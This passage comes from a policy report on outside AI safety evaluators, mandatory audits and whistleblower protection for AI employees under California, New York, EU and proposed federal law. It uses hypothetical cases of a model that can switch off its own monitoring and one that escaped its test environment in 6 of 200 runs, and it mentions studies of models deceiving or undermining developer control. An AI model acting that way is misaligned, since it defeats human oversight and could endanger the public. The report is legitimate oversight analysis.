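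An evaluator also cannot stop a release at any of the four levels. Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 June that a model due for release on the 15th can switch off its own monitoring. The named employee takes a week to reply and rejects the finding. The board committee has no meeting planned before the 20th, so the model goes on sale as planned even though everyone has followed the procedure. The public learns of the problem from the quarterly report at the end of the month.

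Giving evaluators a veto would prevent this, but evaluators make mistakes too, and they don't suffer the consequences of a needless delay. A milder rule would hold a launch until the board has answered any serious finding in writing. The directors would still make the decision, and they could no longer miss the chance by meeting too late. Somebody would still have to define "serious", and the paper doesn't specify what should trigger an escalation to the board.

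### The pilots at OpenAI

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, and Altman then promised "employee level" access at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

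NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls Transluce's pilot at OpenAI much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. OpenAI approves each evaluator and decides on each request for more access.

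Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company may reasonably want to keep an unannounced model secret, but the main reason to have evaluators inside is to study models used internally. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, the public won't learn of it from Transluce's report.

Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. These findings will not pass through the chief executive. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

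Apollo's terms also cover information that employees tell an evaluator but that no document records. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Employees who confide in an evaluator may still worry about being identified, especially after OpenAI dismissed the person who had been METR's technical contact.

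Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI is running them voluntarily, but fears that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to broaden access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The assessments have barely begun, so it is too early to say whether OpenAI will act on what the evaluators find.

### Rules that require outside auditors

Developers can end a voluntary assessment or decline to repeat it. Four measures would require developers to accept some form of outside checking, or at least to commit to it publicly.

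| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the auditor | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State requirement for large frontier developers | The developer | The report is evidence that the developer broke the state's rules |
| European Union's code of practice | In use, and regulators can enforce the law behind it | The developer | The developer must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable |
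| House FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | No duty unless it becomes law | No duty unless it becomes law |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | The company | No legal penalty under the accord |

SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists the law among the regulatory requirements for outside evaluation. Such an audit could catch a developer that leaves something out of its framework. But the auditor checks compliance and doesn't decide whether a particular model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass and still release a dangerous model.

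Developers that sign the European code agree to something closer to a safety test. They must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" examine their models, with exceptions, such as when they search and can't find any. They must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead. A bad evaluation should count heavily, but the developer still makes the decision. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is therefore the only body under these measures with a clear power to keep a model off the market after a bad report.

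Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill, which they took from a broader AI bill, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

The White House accord has moved faster because it needs no vote. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These commitments date from an agreement signed with President Trump on 29 September. A company that ignored a bad audit would embarrass itself and the White House, but a court could not punish it under the accord. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of meeting these commitments, and Mowshowitz considers that claim plausible.

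Under the accord, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired at the hiring deadline, a month earlier, would start without knowing what the company has to achieve. Until the standards were set, the company would have a large say in what counts as good enough.

Companies choose their own auditors in Illinois, in Europe and under the accord, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Lawmakers could instead have a public body assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a common fund. They could also copy Section 10A, which requires a financial auditor to notify the regulator when a board does nothing about a serious illegal act. An AI auditor's duty to report could begin when a developer leaves a serious finding unanswered for a set number of days. The auditor would still have no veto, but the regulator would learn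 of the finding.

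## Legal protection for AI employees who report risks

Employees who work on a model every day see more of it than an auditor who visits once a year. But the laws that protect accountants who report fraud mostly don't protect employees who report a dangerous model that breaks no law. California, New York and the European Union now protect some AI employees who report risks, and members of Congress have proposed similar protection nationwide.

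An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. Two weeks before a launch, an evaluator at a large developer finds that a new model got out of its test environment in 6 of 200 runs. The evaluator may be right to fear that it could escape again after release and do serious damage. The managers want to launch on time, and they may be right that the fault was in the test environment, which engineers have since repaired.

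### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

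Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" who warns that a catastrophic risk from its work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The same protection applies to an employee who reports that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules. The developer also may not make contracts that prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but does not need proof.

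A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model would have to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
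- escape the control of its developer or user

This threshold excludes much of what AI employees have worried about. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, so this part of the act would not protect an employee who pressed a developer to call the police about a similar user. In the example, escaping control is on the list, but the evaluator also has to connect it to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and six escapes in 200 runs don't establish that connection. The evaluator could argue that an escaped model might attack hospitals or banks, and a court would decide whether that belief was reasonable.

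Reporting a breach of the act may be easier. California law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If a developer commits in its framework not to launch any model until it passes a containment test, an evaluator can report the launch of a model that hasn't passed as a violation, without estimating how many people might die. The evaluator has no broken commitment to report if the developer promised only to "consider" the results. A developer that loosens its framework therefore reduces its staff's legal protection.

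California's SB 53 defines covered employees as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An in-house evaluator qualifies, but a network engineer who notices strange traffic from a test may not, even though that engineer could be the first to spot a model escaping. Employees who don't qualify must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them if they report a breach of SB 53 but probably not if they report a danger that breaks no rule. Contractors and outside evaluators aren't covered employees.

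SB 53 also protects a report only if it goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 say they were dismissed for their contact with METR or other outside safety organisations. The act doesn't list those organisations, so the researchers would have a stronger claim under it if they had taken the same concerns to the Attorney General.

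### How a large developer in California must respond

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report internally and anonymously. The company must give the person who reports a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

OpenAI's directors learned of the 2022 test in India only because an employee happened to mention it. Under the law, if a covered employee used the internal channel today to report a breach of the company's framework, the company would have to tell the directors within about three months.

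Three months is too long for the evaluator to wait, because the model launches in two weeks. The company could send its first monthly update two weeks after the launch and truthfully say it had taken no action. The act requires the company to tell the evaluator and the directors what it did, but doesn't require it to delay the launch or fix the model. The Attorney General doesn't have to investigate a report either.

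SB 53 gives employees stronger protection once a company retaliates. The burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley, where most employees still lost. But under SB 53 a judge can also grant a temporary injunction, which applies while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues, and the company can't suspend the injunction by appealing.

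An injunction could bring a dismissed evaluator back to work while the launch is still undecided. Trevor Murray, by contrast, spent more than a decade suing UBS. But an injunction doesn't stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct, so the two sides would still argue about why the evaluator was dismissed.

The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to report a critical incident. A $1 million fine is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. These fines do not apply to retaliation, so an employee who is retaliated against has to bring a case.

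### New York's broader protection

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like the one in California's SB 53. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

AI employees in New York can rely on section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers private employers in every industry. It protects employees, and many independent contractors, who report a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of violations.

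The evaluator would be better protected in New York than in California, because they wouldn't need to show that 50 people might die. New York employees normally have to try to tell their employer before they go to a public authority, but the evaluator has already done so. Section 740 doesn't require the managers to reconsider the launch.

### The European directive and the AI Office's reporting tool

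The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, those laws have included the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it protects some outside evaluators whom SB 53 does not cover.

A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months. Following up means checking whether the report is accurate and, where appropriate, dealing with the breach. Public authorities have similar duties. These rules come closer than the American ones to requiring action, but feedback that takes three months would come too late if a launch is two weeks away.

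If a company dismisses someone who has made a report, the directive presumes that the report was the reason unless the company proves otherwise. It also protects people who go public after earlier reports led to no appropriate action, or when the public faces an imminent danger.

The evaluator would have to describe a breach of the AI Act, not just a danger. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the evaluator could argue that launching a model that may escape breaks this duty. The managers could answer that they assessed the risk and reached a different conclusion. The directive would protect the evaluator even if the managers turned out to be right, as long as the evaluator had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true.

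The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. For the first eight months, someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection. A report through the tool can now reach an institution with the power to restrict a model's sale, a power that no recipient of reports under SB 53 clearly has.

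However, the directive works through national laws. An evaluator in Dublin or Paris can use those laws against a local employer, but many of the people who test frontier models work in the United States, and an evaluator in San Francisco would probably struggle to use them against a Californian employer.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill in May 2025. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects three kinds of report:

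- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak protection against foreign spies would fit the last category well.

The second category matters most for model testing, because it doesn't require a violation of the law. The phrase "substantial and specific" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied that standard for decades without requiring that a catastrophe happen first. Judges have asked how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be.

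The evaluator has fairly good answers to the first two, since the model escaped in 3% of runs and the launch is two weeks away. The severity of the harm is harder to judge because the evaluator doesn't know what an escaped model would do. A statement like Jacob Coxon's, that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, would be less likely to count as specific.

The bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could undo much of this protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could cite almost anything it had done as one. In the example, the managers repaired the test environment, and a court might find that appropriate even if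 the model remained dangerous.

Read literally, the wording also fits badly with a first warning, because when the evaluator first tells the managers about the escapes, they haven't yet had a chance to respond badly. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but the evaluator can't be sure of that before speaking. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger.

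Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, but could win double back pay, as under Dodd-Frank, and compensation for other losses. The bill protects internal reports on the same terms as reports to the government. Dodd-Frank, by contrast, didn't protect Paul Somers, because he had reported only internally. The bill offers no reward for reporting, and it doesn't require the company or any regulator to address the danger.

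### Where the federal proposals stand

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists it at the committee stage.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. In the Senate, a vote to bring the bill to the floor failed 50 to 46, according to POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. By mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text, possibly without further debate in the Senate. The negotiators would have to agree to add the amendment unless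 one of the versions already contained it.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, with double back pay if the company punishes them. The summary doesn't mention reports of dangers that break no law. But the draft would require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a launch that broke a framework would count as a violation.

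For three years, the same draft would override state laws that specifically target AI model development, but it would leave generally applicable laws in place. New York's labour law would therefore survive, but courts might have to decide whether SB 53's whistleblower section would too. If it didn't, an evaluator in California could lose both the protection for reporting a catastrophic danger and the chance of a quick injunction.

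The FRONTIER Act, which came from this draft, focuses on what developers must assess and report, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models, Kelley reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Such rules could help whistleblowers indirectly. If the law required developers to keep a model inside its test environment, the evaluator's finding would describe a violation, so even a narrow whistleblower law would cover it.

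The table applies each set of rules to the evaluator.

| Rules | Is the evaluator protected? | Who has to respond to the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if the launch breaks the company's framework or the evaluator can reasonably connect an escape to a catastrophe | The company, with monthly updates and a quarterly report to directors |
| New York, section 740 | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific | Nobody |
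| EU directive | Yes, with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act, if a member state's law applies | The company or authority that receives the report, normally within three months |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Probably, but the managers' response may have to be inadequate | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, if the launch breaks federal AI law | Nobody, under its whistleblower section |

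### Silencing agreements, outsiders and shares

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but identify three gaps. First, the bills protect employees only after they have reported a risk. They would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking employees to sign one. Employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable may obey it.

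The SEC treats such an agreement as a violation even if it never silences anyone. One case in its 2024 fiscal year led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also forbids developers from making these agreements with covered employees. The federal bills could copy either rule.

The second gap concerns outside testers whom the developer doesn't pay. The Grassley bill defines an employer as someone who pays for a person's work. METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, so the bill would probably not protect its staff if OpenAI retaliated against them. A developer can also punish an outside tester by closing their account. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

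The third gap is company shares, which can be worth far more than an employee's salary. Suppose the evaluator earns $300,000 a year and would lose $3 million in shares if dismissed. After a year out of work, double back pay would come to $600,000, a fifth of the shares' value. The bill also allows compensation for other losses, but a court might consider shares in a private company too speculative to count. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that explicitly lists taking back shares as a form of retaliation.

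Gitau and colleagues add that the bill doesn't mention immigration status. An employee whose visa depends on the job might have to leave the country long before winning a case.

### Trade secrets, security and weak claims

Developers have reason to resist broader protection because a report about a danger may also reveal trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that lawmakers must weigh useful disclosures against legitimate trade secrets, but argues that Grassley's bill protects more people than SB 53 while safeguarding employers' interests.

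The bill protects company secrets mainly by limiting who can receive a protected report. It covers reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to journalists. However, employees can report to any member of Congress, and not every congressional office is equipped to protect the design of an unreleased model. Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosure to the public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. That would help when a regulator does nothing, but any secrets disclosed this way would stay public.

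Some details could also help attackers, since a precise account of how the model escaped could show someone else how to get another model out. To limit this risk, SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. It also requires state officials to strongly consider the risks to security and trade secrets before they pass a report on to other parts of government. This is better than keeping the employee silent, because the authorities need the details to judge the danger.

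A harder problem is that an employee who expects to lose their job could report a vague danger first and then call the dismissal retaliation. Without a legal rule to compare the report with, a court would have to judge a technical disagreement. Evidence from finance is somewhat reassuring, since Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous lawsuits even where whistleblowers could earn large rewards. Grassley's bill offers no reward, so it gives people less reason to invent a claim.

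Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. This would help in a case like Ryan Beiermeister's, where outsiders have little evidence except timing. But safety evaluators report dangers as part of their ordinary work. An evaluator who reports a serious fault every month would always be within the 90 days, and the company would have to rebut the presumption if it dismissed that person for any reason. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the presumption only to concerns that the company had rejected or left unanswered.

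Gitau and colleagues also propose fines for companies that retaliate, of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million per violation. A company might settle weak claims to avoid the risk of a fine, but it would also have a much stronger reason to review a dismissal before making it.

### Company policies and the first year of use

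SB 53 makes some of the promises in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reporting policies legal duties towards covered employees. OpenAI promises an update within thirty days, which is close to the monthly update the act requires, and Anthropic's quarterly reports to its board match the act's minimum. The remaining promises are easier to change because a company can rewrite its own policy.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when its shares began trading in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects them if they report conduct that they reasonably believe misleads investors, which could include false statements about the safety of the company's models. It would not cover the evaluator's warning unless the company had also told investors something untrue about the risk.

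Little is known yet about whether employees use the new laws. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed. These totals will exclude reports made only within the company. If only a few people have written to the Attorney General, the office may also have to withhold most details to avoid identifying them.

There appear to be no public court decisions on SB 53's whistleblower section and no public penalties connected with an employee's report. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI won't test the act directly, because he lost his job before it took effect. AIWI's survey of employees at six developers may give the first evidence of whether staff trust the internal reporting channels.

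California could learn more by asking large developers each year how many safety reports they received, how many they confirmed, and how many changed a release. This would add little work, because companies already have to record how they responded to a report to send the monthly updates.
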